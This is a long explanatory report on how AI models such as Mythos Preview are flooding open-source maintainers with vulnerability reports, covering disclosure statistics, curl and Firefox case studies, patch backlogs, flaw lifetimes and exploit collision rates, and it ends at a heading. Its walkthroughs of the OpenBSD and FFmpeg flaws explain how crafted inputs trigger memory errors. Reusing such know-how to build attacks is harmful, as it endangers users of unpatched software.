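Anthropic's public dashboard shows how far its own findings had moved through this process by 2 November 2026. *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (EconoTimes, 2026) still gave the same totals on 30 November.

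| Step | Who does it | What limits it | Anthropic's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaw | AI model | computing budget | 37,966 |
| Review | outside security firms | experts' time | 6,376 reviewed, 6,009 confirmed |
| Private report | Anthropic or one of the firms | how many reports maintainers can absorb | 5,087 |
| Acknowledgement | maintainers | time to read the report | 3,635 |
| Fix | maintainers | time and knowledge of the code | 629 |
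| Release | maintainers | release schedule | no separate count |
| Copying to older versions | maintainers | manual work that is easy to forget | no count |
| Installation | users and administrators | testing and downtime | no count |

The firms had reviewed 17% of the candidates. Maintainers had responded to 71% of the reports they received. Only 12% of the reported flaws, or less than 2% of the candidates, had a patch.

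Outside firms had reviewed only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 (63%) directly, without the same check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. So about 4,100 of the confirmed flaws don't appear among the reviewed reports. Some are duplicates or were already known, but Anthropic says that many are waiting because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them.

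Review is also falling further behind. On 8 October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate bugs and had reviewed about 6,000. Less than four weeks later, it had 8,000 to 9,000 more candidates but had reviewed only a few hundred more.

### Why 12% is not a failure rate

The 12% isn't a failure rate, because maintainers haven't finished with every report. Suppose a company sends maintainers 100 bug reports a month, and they fix each bug exactly five months later. After six months, they have fixed only the first 100 of 600 bugs. The patch rate is 17%, even though every bug will eventually be patched.

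Many of Anthropic's reports were similarly recent. By 22 May it had disclosed 1,596 flaws, 97 of which had been patched, according to figures it published that day. So at least two-thirds of the November total went out later. Some of the unreviewed reports will be false alarms, and some real bugs are in code that maintainers don't consider worth fixing. Anthropic also misses some patches because maintainers don't always announce them, but outsiders can't easily check even the 629. VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger where Anthropic lists its reports.

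Still, recent reports can't account for the whole backlog. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws disclosed by 22 May, 61% of those flaws would have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of the flaws were probably duplicates, which Anthropic has since stopped counting, and removing them would lower that share. But many of the patches were presumably for later reports, which would raise it.

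In May, Anthropic reported that high- and critical-severity flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. That average could include only flaws that had already been patched, so early in the programme it was skewed toward those that were quick to patch. Several maintainers had told the company that they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

Companies that fix their own code can move faster because they don't need to wait for a volunteer in another organisation to read a report and agree to the change. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, compared with 97 patched in open-source projects by then.

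### From bad reports to too many good ones

Until early 2026, maintainers complained mainly about worthless reports. People used AI to write long descriptions of flaws that did not exist, and curl received so many that it closed its bug bounty on 1 February. By April the problem had changed, according to Daniel Stenberg's blog post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Curl was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate, and about 15–16% described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI tools became common. In an informal poll, developers of the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python and many other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend.

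The quality of bug reports was still uneven. Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF told Axios in March that many people submitting reports could not answer follow-up questions about the flaws. He estimated that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week, while some now got hundreds at once (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026).

Better reports can make more work than bad ones, because a maintainer can close a nonsensical report, but a real flaw needs a fix, an advisory and a release. In September 2025 curl received three or four reports a week. By the following May it was receiving more than one a day, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* recounts receiving about ten a day for several days in October 2026. Across all software, CVE records reached 88,601 by 29 October, up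 125% on the same date in 2025. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* notes that mostly unpaid volunteers deal with the CVEs that affect open-source projects.

In July 2026, curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. daniel.haxx.se's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes the relief among the maintainers, who could review new features again and take holidays. The feared backlog did not arrive when the month ended. Stenberg's *2026 August* (2026) counts seven reports in the first week, one of them a real but minor vulnerability. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, followed with a break of nearly three weeks from 17 September. Gascón's *Newsletter #017* (2026) reports that it still published 34 CVEs that month, its highest monthly total. Neither had an emergency during its break, although attackers could have found and used flaws without the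 maintainers knowing.

In a more lasting response to the October surge, curl has required people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public since 26 October. Only more serious flaws stay private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, hoped that more people would help assess reports and check fixes before a release. He accepted that attackers would get slightly more time to use these flaws. Curl could not ignore the minor flaws, because the CVE system has an appeals process and someone else would then issue the record.

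One of the first tests of the policy was a batch from Anthropic's free scanning service, which curl had joined voluntarily. The service sent 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email and rated 44 of them low. The maintainers' verdicts appear in Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

- Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- Thirty-six were ordinary bugs.
- Three were not bugs at all.
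- One had the facts backwards, and its suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

The scanner was therefore good at finding defects but poor at rating their security impact. Users had never run into most of the defects, but 41 of the 45 still needed fixing, and 11 of those were still open two weeks after the email arrived. When another 25 low-severity findings came in early December, the maintainers put them off until after the next release. They already had 19 CVEs to publish with it, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*.

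Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes a service meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious bugs. There may be few volunteer projects that can do this.

### Ninety-nine reports instead of thousands

In the pilot that Wolf and Cochran describe, GitHub and Microsoft did more of the work themselves before sending out their 99 reports. According to *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, a Microsoft model scanned the code and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked the remaining findings by hand, spending about two days per project on average, and worked out a fix for each flaw they reported.

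The projects were AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. By 15 November their maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, but only 14 of the fixes had reached an official release. The success rate is therefore 56% if all fixes count, but 14% if only those users could install as part of a release do.

The 56% is far above Anthropic's 12%, which suggests that careful filtering and ready-made fixes help. But this isn't a controlled comparison, because all six projects had already received money and training from a GitHub fund, and they averaged only 16 or 17 reports each.

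A maintainer of ImageMagick said that it normally took 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand a security report before starting on a fix. At that pace, curl's ten reports a day in October would have taken five to ten hours a day to read. One person working full time would need between 15 months and two and a half years to read all 5,087 of Anthropic's reports. A Netty maintainer said that the bottleneck was now maintainers' limited time to fix vulnerabilities, rather than finding them.

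### A public fix gives the flaw away

Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the maintainers privately and publishes the details only after a fix is available or a deadline, usually 90 days, has passed. Secrecy protects users only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime.

Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that someone else finds a given flaw. Over 90 days, the chance is about 6%, so waiting adds little risk. If the monthly chance is 20%, the chance over 90 days is about 49%.

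Independent rediscovery seems to be getting more common. Maintainers of curl and the load balancer HAProxy have received reports of the same flaw from different people several days in a row, according to etn.se's *New problem*. VulnCheck found several flaws that were patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic says it is also seeing more rediscovery.

An open-source fix also becomes public before most people have installed it, and anyone who compares the old and new code can see roughly what was wrong. Stenberg describes an "army of AI-using researchers" who run each newly announced curl fix through their models to look for omissions and similar mistakes, and attackers can do the same.

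From 1 January 2027, Anthropic will therefore shorten its own deadline from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for others. It will also publish full technical details 30 days after a patch instead of 45 (Anthropic, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). If attackers are already using a flaw, the deadline remains seven days. Unreviewed findings from the scanning service are exempt.

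The new deadlines should push vendors to act, but a flaw that becomes public without a patch is worse for users than one that stays secret. Some of Anthropic's reports of serious flaws had already passed the old 90-day deadline without public disclosure, and Anthropic gave those maintainers another 30 days. If volunteers can't work faster, the shorter deadline will expose more unpatched flaws. Anthropic may extend the deadline when maintainers are making progress, and it promises to send reports no faster than they can handle them.

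Anthropic bases its case on rediscovery and faster repairs, but gives no measurement of the time between a fix's release and the first attack. VulnCheck's count of two exploited CVEs also doesn't show how soon after a fix attackers used them.

Maintainers can shorten the dangerous period for a serious flaw by publishing the fix and the release together. In October, curl brought a release forward by a few weeks to fix its first high-severity flaw since 2023. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) kept the details secret until release day.

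### Fixes that never reach a release

Many projects fail to get every fix to users promptly. Developers usually make a fix in the main branch, the copy of the code that will become the next version, and then have to copy it to the versions people use. If a fix appears in the main branch today, the release follows in 30 days and a company installs it 20 days later, attackers will have had 50 days to study the fix. If the maintainers forget to copy the fix, users can install every update and still have the flaw.

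Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, scanned public projects for such omissions, which he calls backport gaps. He said in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, an interview with Bressers (2026), that the results were "in the thousands" and included serious flaws in popular projects. Because the scan was automated and Nisimi works for a security vendor, the results are better evidence that the problem is common than of its exact size.

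According to Nisimi, the maintainers generally knew they were fixing a vulnerability. Their commits often cited the security advisory's number, which made the gaps easy for him to find and would make them just as easy for an attacker to find. Only the maintainers know which versions they still support, so they tend to copy fixes to them by hand. Some projects have a label that is supposed to start the copying automatically, but nobody applies it or the automation doesn't work.

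Reliably copying patches to older branches takes a lot of work. For its December release, curl was copying 43 patches to the three older branches it keeps secure, and Stenberg said this was the main reason releases had become more laborious.

### Who could do the missing work?

The most direct remedy is to send a patch with each report. Trail of Bits' *Issues found* tracks an initiative that does this across 70 codebases. Around August 2026, projects had merged fixes for 466 of 2,036 reported bugs (23%), and fixes for another 213 were awaiting a decision. Anthropic's rate is lower, at 12%, but it also includes patches where it can, so the difference may have more to do with the engineers who worked alongside maintainers. At curl, a few of the patches that came with the 45 findings were almost exactly right. More often, a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix.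 Even patches that pass every test need review because they are often wrong.

Paying maintainers would give them more time, and GitHub has funded some since November 2024. GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale* (2025) describes the first 71 projects, whose maintainers received money for taking part in a three-week security programme. In a later round of 50 projects, 92% turned on five basic security features, according to TechTargetジャパン's *OSSのセキュリティは何から？* (2026). That result doesn't show whether the projects now fix flaws faster. Commercial users have been slow to pay maintainers themselves. During its July break, curl kept supporting paying customers but gained no new ones.

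Industry coalitions can share the work of handling reports. Anthropic works with Alpha-Omega, an OpenSSF project, to help maintainers process and triage them, though neither has published figures on how many more flaws get fixed as a result. Volunteers may be adding more capacity at curl. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026* reports that by late November the project had merged code from over 200 people in 2026, more than in any earlier year. He thinks that public vulnerability reports gave newcomers more places to start and that AI tools helped many of them. The experienced maintainers now spend more of their time reviewing other people's changes, so curl limits each contributor to two open proposals at a time.

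Automatic updates could shorten the last step, installation, but only for fixes that maintainers have included in a release. Anthropic advises developers to make updating as easy as possible and to press users who still run vulnerable versions to update. Operators of power stations or hospitals may need to test an update and schedule downtime before installing it, so they also need protections that don't depend on a patch, such as multi-factor authentication and restrictive network settings.

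## How do serious flaws survive for decades, and does fixing them use up the supply?

Maintainers can clear their backlog only if the supply of flaws shrinks as they fix them. Many of the flaws AI models now report are old, and a few had survived more than 15 years of expert review and heavy testing. The reasons they survived give some idea of how many similar flaws remain.

### Four flaws that reviewers missed

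| Flaw | Years in the code | Earlier scrutiny | Kind of error | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, in OpenSSL | 2012–2014 | a second developer's review, very wide use | missing length check | a Google engineer and the Finnish company Codenomicon, independently |
| Shellshock, in Bash | 1989–2014 | 25 years of use on Unix-like systems | runs text that it should only store | one Unix specialist |
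| Crash flaw in OpenBSD | 1998–2026 | an operating system known for its security | missing check combined with a number overflow | Mythos Preview |
| Video flaw in FFmpeg | 2010–2026 | years of intensive fuzzing | a counter reaches a reserved value | Mythos Preview |

Heartbleed, the leak in the heartbeat parser, is the youngest of the four and should have been the easiest to find. In 2015 the journalist Hanno Böck showed that an ordinary fuzzer with a sanitizer could find it within hours. It lasted two years because hardly anyone had tested that code that way.

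Shellshock was a flaw in Bash, the program that interprets typed commands on most Linux computers. Bash can receive a function definition through an environment variable, a named piece of text that one program passes to another. Because of the flaw, Bash also ran any command that came after the definition. When a developer wrote this feature in 1989, the text normally came from the same user who was running Bash, so the flaw gave users no new abilities. Later, web servers began to put text from visitors' requests into environment variables, which let strangers run commands on the server. The flaw caused no crash or memory error, so a sanitizer would not have detected it. Within days of the first patch, researchers found several more flaws in the same part of Bash.

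Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* how the OpenBSD flaw let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. When a computer sends data over the internet, the receiver reports which ranges of bytes have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported range was plausible, but not the start. The missing check is normally harmless, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10.

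A second mistake crashed the machine if one report closed the only gap in the list and also opened a new one, because OpenBSD tried to attach the new gap to the entry it had just deleted. It seemed impossible for one report to do this, since the start of its range would have to be both below the gap and above the highest byte already acknowledged.

But OpenBSD compared two positions by subtracting one from the other as signed 32-bit numbers and checking the sign of the result. Suppose the gap starts at 1,000, the highest acknowledged byte is 2,000, and an attacker sends a start of 2,147,485,000. Subtracting 1,000 gives 2,147,484,000. This is more than the largest signed 32-bit number, 2,147,483,647, so the result wraps round to a negative number and OpenBSD treats the start as below the gap. Subtracting 2,000 gives 2,147,483,000, which fits and stays positive, so OpenBSD also treats the start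 as above the highest acknowledged byte. The comparison works for real positions, which are never that far apart. A reviewer who looked at any one of these pieces of code would have had a good reason not to examine it further.

FFmpeg processes video for nearly every major service that handles it. Its decoder for H.264, a common video format, divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each block of pixels. The table's entries have 16 bits, and the value 65,535 means no slice owns the block yet. The slice counter has 32 bits and no limit. Real videos use a handful of slices per frame, but an attacker can build a frame with 65,536. Slice numbers start at zero, so the last slice is number 65,535, the same value that marks a block as having no owner. The decoder therefore mistakes a block that doesn't exist for part of that slice and writes outside its buffer.

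The reserved value dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 made it dangerous. According to Anthropic, automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. Carlini and colleagues think an attacker would struggle to do more with the flaw than crash the program, so it is not among the most serious.

### How long do flaws usually last?

Famous cases are a poor guide to the typical flaw. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) measured how long vulnerabilities lasted in 11 open-source projects. Developers rarely record when a flaw entered the code, so the researchers estimated the date from when developers had last changed the lines involved in each fix. The estimate for a single flaw can be far off, but an average over many flaws is more reliable.

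The main result in TU Darmstadt's *Paper accepted at USENIX Security '22* is that flaws stayed in the code for four years on average before someone found and fixed them. The average was about two years in Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, and about seven in OpenSSL. A separate study, *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, found that half of the flaws it examined went unfixed for more than a year, and that a vulnerability resulted from at least four code changes on average. The FFmpeg flaw has a similar history. Such histories help explain why reviewers miss these flaws, since each reviewer may see only one harmless-looking change.

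Linux gives better dates because its developers often label a fix with the earlier change that caused the bug. Jenny Guanni Qu used these labels in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20* (2026) to measure the lifetimes of about 125,000 bugs. The average was 2.1 years, and the longest was more than 20. Most were ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities.

All these averages underestimate how long flaws last, because they leave out the flaws that nobody has found yet. Suppose flaws survive for ten years on average, and each has the same chance of discovery at any moment. Ten years after a release, people will have found about 63% of its flaws, and those will have lasted only 4.2 years on average, less than half the true average.

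The same bias makes trends hard to interpret. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* reports that the average age of the flaws fixed each year has been rising, partly because the code itself is getting older, which leaves room for older flaws. The study also found that fuzzers had not significantly shortened the lifetimes of memory-related flaws. This doesn't show that fuzzing failed, because a new fuzzer may find many old flaws at first, which raises the average age of the flaws fixed that year.

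### Surviving a trillion runs

As with the million test messages, a flaw that each random input triggers with probability p survives n runs with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a trillion, the flaw has a 37% chance of surviving a trillion runs. One machine doing 1,000 runs a second would take about 32 years to complete a trillion, and a thousand such machines would take 12 days. Ten trillion runs would cut the flaw's chance of survival to about 0.005%, but a flaw with p of one in 100 trillion would still have a 90% chance of surviving them.

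Suppose a program has ten flaws that random inputs trigger about once in a million runs, ten that they trigger once in ten million, ten once in 100 million, and so on. Each tenfold increase in testing finds roughly ten more flaws. The first ten take a few million runs to find, and the ten found with the sixth increase take a few trillion.

Real fuzzing seems to behave like this. In *Fuzzing* (2020), Böhme and Falk analysed more than four processor-years of fuzzing on almost 300 open-source programs. With twice as many machines, a tester can find the known bugs in half the time, but might need to double the number of machines to find just one more bug within the same 24 hours. At that rate, ten more bugs would take 1,024 times as many machines, and 20 more about a million times as many.

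A tool that reasons about code may not follow this curve, because p depends on how the tester chooses inputs as well as on the flaw. Random changes to a video file will practically never produce a frame with 65,536 slices, but an agent that finds a 16-bit table beside a 32-bit counter can build such a frame on its first try.

Agents miss things too, and whether one finds a given flaw is partly luck. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview on OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000. The run that found the crash flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. If the chance was one in a thousand per run, a thousand runs would have missed the flaw 37% of the time. About 3,000 runs, costing $60,000, would have cut that risk to 5%. A flaw that the model finds once in a million runs would cost around $20 million to find. The calculation is rough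 because the agents concentrated on different files, but it suggests that agents may face a similar curve with a different starting point. The thousand runs also produced several dozen other findings, so the first part of that curve is cheap.

The odds of finding a bug can jump suddenly when a better model arrives, which has no equivalent in fuzzing. Carlini and colleagues ran three models once on each of the same roughly 7,000 entry points in OSS-Fuzz projects and graded the crashes from 1 (basic) to 5 (full control of the program). Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each produced between 150 and 175 crashes of grade 1 and about 100 of grade 2. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in those two grades and took full control of ten fully patched programs, which neither older model managed to do.

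### Are vulnerabilities sparse or dense?

Security researchers call vulnerabilities sparse if fixing them noticeably reduces the supply, and dense if it doesn't. If a program has 500 flaws and its developers fix 271, they have removed 54% of an attacker's options. If it has 50,000, the same number of fixes removes about 0.5%.

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), the security engineer Eric Rescorla examined whether fixing flaws uses up the supply. If it did, reports of flaws in a given version of an operating system should have become rarer as that version aged. He found little evidence of this in the public records. He also argued that looking for flaws might do more harm than good, because publishing a flaw helps attackers against everyone who hasn't patched, and if flaws are plentiful, attackers would probably never have found that one themselves.

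A year later, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful result in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They followed OpenBSD through 15 versions and seven and a half years, and dated each flaw by tracing it through the code's history. The first version they studied already contained 62% of the reported vulnerabilities. Reports of these old flaws showed a statistically significant decline over time, but it was slow, and the flaws' median lifetime was at least 2.6 years.

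Rescorla had to rely on less precise dates, so Ozment and Schechter's evidence is better. But a falling rate of reports can also mean that people have found all the flaws their methods can find, or that fewer people are looking. OpenBSD added the code with the crash flaw in 1998, the year the study's data begin, so the flaw was present for almost the whole period, yet none of the counts include it.

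The argument came back in 2014, when the security writer Bruce Schneier asked whether the US government should fix the flaws it finds or keep them for its own use. He thought flaws were probably plentiful. Dan Geer, a security specialist, thought they were scarce enough to run out. In a speech that year, he proposed that the government offer ten times any competing bid for every vulnerability and publish them all. He pointed out that removing one flaw is a real improvement if there are only six, but makes no detectable difference if there are 6,000.

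*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) uses the theory of computation and finds no reason to think the supply has a practical limit. It draws on the mathematical notion of density, in which there is always another point between any two, and on the halting problem, the proof that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. The conclusion may be true of all the software people could write, but one release of one program is a finite text with a finite number of places to go wrong, and the theory can't be used to determine whether it has 50 flaws or 50,000.

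Overlap between independent searches gives a better clue. Suppose one team finds 60 flaws in a program, another finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's flaws, so if it has also found about half of all the flaws, there are about 100 in total. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. The duplicate reports that curl's maintainers and Anthropic have noticed are therefore mildly good news, because they suggest that today's models can find only a limited number of flaws. But many of the people sending those reports use the same few models, which presumably miss the same flaws.

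### Firefox in 2026

Mozilla has provided the best test so far, because it has searched Firefox, a large program, with successive models and published much of what it found. Firefox had long had a full-time security team, continuous fuzzing and a bug bounty. According to the monthly counts that Willison reproduces, Mozilla fixed 17 to 31 security bugs a month in 2025, for a total of 258.

In February 2026, Anthropic began sending Mozilla flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that 14 of the 22 flaws were high-severity. The model also found dozens of bugs that didn't affect security.

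Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes the system Mozilla then built on top of its fuzzing infrastructure. Many agents work in parallel, each on one file. Mozilla in effect tells each agent that this part of the code contains a bug and asks it to find the bug and write a test that triggers it. The system discards suspected bugs that no test can reproduce, removes duplicates, and passes the rest to Firefox's engineers. Once the system was working, Mozilla could easily swap in a stronger model.

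Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, called this "an extraordinary number". Across all its April releases, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, 64% more than in all of 2025. Of the 152 bugs beyond those 271, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla found 111 itself, about a third with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third with fuzzing and other older methods.

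Some of the flaws were about as old as those in OpenBSD and FFmpeg. One was in 20-year-old code for XSLT, a language that transforms documents. Another, a 15-year-old bug in a minor page element, appeared only when several distant parts of the browser were in unusual states at once. Fuzzers had missed a third for years. A table with more than 65,535 rows triggered it by overflowing a 16-bit field, much as the slices did in FFmpeg.

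Few of these flaws would have let an attacker take over a computer. Mozilla rates a flaw as high severity when a sanitizer reports certain memory errors, without checking whether anyone could build a working attack. Firefox also runs each website in a sandbox, a process with few privileges, so an attacker usually needs to combine several flaws.

In *The zero-days are numbered*, published with the April release, Mozilla took a clear side in the old dispute, writing that "the defects are finite" and that developers would soon be able to find them all. It reasoned that Mythos Preview could find every kind of flaw that human experts could, and had found none that an elite human researcher could not have found. Mozilla doubted that future models would discover wholly new kinds of flaw, because Firefox is designed to be modular so that people can understand it.

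The conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence. Elite researchers could have found those 271 flaws but had not, and some had gone undetected for 15 or 20 years. A flaw that neither people nor the model can find would also be missing from Mozilla's records, so Mozilla can't use those records to rule out such flaws. Two weeks later, Mozilla wrote more cautiously that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs.

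It had not reached the bottom by autumn either. In September, Firefox moved to a release every two weeks. Three of the releases since then have published counts:

| Release | Vulnerabilities fixed |
|---|---|
| Late September 2026 | 76 |
| Firefox 159, 27 October | 167 |
| Firefox 161, 24 November | 110 |

The September count comes from Antipov (2026), in *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими*, and the October count from Arghire (2026), in *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*. According to OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 159* (2026), 108 of the 167 were of high severity. The November count comes from OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 161* (2026), which lists most of the 110 as memory errors. In 2025, Mozilla fixed about ten security bugs every two weeks, so each autumn release fixed roughly eight to 17 times as many.

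Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla used to group the memory flaws it found internally under a single CVE and now publishes an advisory for each. In Firefox 150, three CVEs had covered 316 bugs. CVE totals from before and after the change will therefore show a sharp rise that is partly due to the new way of counting. The 2025 and April figures above count bugs rather than CVEs, so they are safer to compare with the autumn ones. Braun and Kerschbaumer also confirm that Mozilla is still using the leading models to find flaws, though they don't say how many each model found.

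So seven months of intensive work did not exhaust the supply of flaws in Firefox, one of the best-defended programs in the world. It's harder to say whether the supply shrank. Two of the three autumn releases fixed more than 100 flaws each. Since each release covers only two weeks, that is not much slower than in April. But if Mozilla was using better models by then, or spending more on each file, it could have kept up that pace even as the number of remaining flaws fell. To find out, Mozilla would have to run the same model with the same budget repeatedly on an unchanged version of Firefox and count the new flaws each time.

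AISLE, a company that sells AI vulnerability discovery, accepts in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that the number of security bugs is finite, but it expects discoveries to continue because each more capable model exposes bugs that earlier tools couldn't reach. AISLE would lose business if the supply ran out, but the Firefox record fits its argument so far. Opus 4.6 had already searched parts of the browser and found 22 security bugs when Mythos Preview found 271. The searches differed in scale as well as in model, so the jump overstates the improvement. The test on 7,000 entry points is a cleaner comparison and also fits AISLE's argument.

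Mozilla did close one route of attack. Researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by altering prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects take their default behaviour. Mozilla responded with a design change that freezes the prototypes in the privileged part of the browser, instead of patching each case. In logs from 2026, AI agents tried this route many times and failed. The change dealt with undiscovered flaws of this type as well as known ones, which individual patches could not have done.

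### New code brings new flaws

Even if developers found every flaw in the current version of a program, later changes would introduce new ones. In Ozment and Schechter's study of OpenBSD, 38% of the reported vulnerabilities had entered the code after the first version they examined.

In a simple model, the supply of bugs can level off without running out. At OpenAI's rate of 1.2 bugs per 100 code changes, a project with 1,000 changes a month would gain 12 bugs a month. If its developers find and fix 20% of the existing bugs each month, the total, counted just before each month's repairs, settles at 60 (12 ÷ 0.2), whether it starts higher or lower. If AI tools double the number of changes and the rate of mistakes stays the same, the total settles at 120. The developers would have to find and fix 40% of the bugs each month to get back to 60.

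It is less certain whether AI-written code has more flaws than human code. Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools, reported in 2025 that AI models introduced a known type of security flaw in 45% of its coding tasks. But Veracode chose tasks that are easy to do insecurely, gave no comparable figure for human programmers, and used models that are now well out of date. Mozilla is less worried about the rate of mistakes than about AI tools producing code that people can't follow. It warns that bugs could then become harder to find at least as fast as bug-finding tools improve. Mozilla's argument that the supply of bugs is finite depends on people being able to understand Firefox.

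The same models can check new code before anyone uses it. In the spring, Mozilla planned to have its system scan every change as it arrives, and expected this to work at least as well as searching file by file. Reading a few hundred changed lines is a much smaller job than searching decades of old code. But a scanner that reads only those lines will still miss some flaws. To catch the FFmpeg flaw in 2010, it would have had to connect the rewrite with a choice another programmer made in 2003.

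## Has attacking software become more expensive?

Patching can be worthwhile even if it never eliminates every flaw, as long as it makes the remaining ones harder for attackers to get. Counts of fixed bugs don't measure this. Fixing 271 flaws would more than double an attacker's search in a program with 500 equally findable flaws, but would hardly lengthen it in one with 50,000. Fixing flaws that no attacker could have used wouldn't lengthen it at all.

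A better measure would be the price an attacker must pay for a usable flaw. Nobody can observe this directly, because attackers and their suppliers keep their dealings secret. The indirect evidence is how long flaws stay secret, what buyers offer for them, and how often defenders catch attackers using them.

### How long does a secret flaw last?

An exploit is code that uses a flaw to attack a program. It loses much of its value if somebody else finds and reports the flaw, because the maintainers can then patch it. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart of RAND, a US research organisation, measured how soon this happens. They had rare access to a private collection of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, which belonged to a vulnerability research group they call BUSBY. They thought the collection was fairly representative of what a sophisticated government might hold.

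After BUSBY found a flaw, the exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before an outsider found and disclosed the same flaw. A quarter of the exploits lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. Ablon and Bogart tested whether features such as the operating system or public source code predicted how long an exploit lasted. They found none that did, but they had usable dates for only 127 exploits, so they could have missed real differences.

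*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* calculated a collision rate, which is the share of one party's secret vulnerabilities that someone else finds independently in a given period. The median was 5.76% a year and 0.87% per 90 days. Over the 14 years of data, the rate was about 40%.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), a second study from the same year, found higher rates. It examined 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, reported in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL. At least two parties had independently reported 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. For OpenSSL it was 3.5%, but that was two flaws out of 57, and OpenSSL's records list only one of Heartbleed's two discoverers.

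The two studies measured different things. Ablon and Bogart compared flaws held by BUSBY, a private group, with those that became public, so they would have counted a flaw as still secret even if a foreign intelligence agency had found it and kept quiet. Herr and colleagues counted pairs of people who reported the same flaw, often after searching the same popular program with similar tools. The flaws differed too, because BUSBY kept ones it could turn into exploits, while companies receive reports of every kind of flaw. Data from the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, which Herr and colleagues cite, suggest that the kind of flaw affects how often people report duplicates. In those data, 16.9% of the most severe flaws had duplicate reports, compared with 28.1% in the next tier.

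Another difference makes the higher rates too low for flaws that their finders keep secret. Herr and colleagues could detect a second discovery only if it came before the patch, since hardly anyone reports a patched flaw. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the first report. A secret flaw has no patch, so other people have years to find it.

If the yearly collision rate is c, the share of a stockpile that is still secret after t years is (1 − c)^t:

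| Yearly collision rate | Basis | Still secret after five years | Time until half are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.76% | Ablon and Bogart's median | 74% | 11.7 years |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, all four programs | 51% | 5.1 years |
| 21.9% | Herr and colleagues, Android | 29% | 2.8 years |
| 50% | hypothetical | 3% | 1 year |

The first row doesn't fit Ablon and Bogart's own survival data, in which half the exploits were gone after 5.07 years, not 11.7. An average life of 6.9 years implies a loss rate of about 13.5% a year if the risk is constant. The 5.76% is probably lower because it is the median of the yearly rates, so a few years with many collisions hardly affect it. It is also based on a larger group of exploits, including some whose status was uncertain. People often quote the 5.7% figure in debates about whether governments should stockpile flaws, but the survival data suggest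 that BUSBY's exploits were lost about twice as fast as that, which brings the two studies' results much closer together.

Even a high collision rate may not trouble an attacker much. One team of exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that customers were happy if an exploit stayed secret for at least 12 months. With a collision rate of 50% a year, half the exploits would still stay secret that long.

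### Do AI systems find the same flaws?

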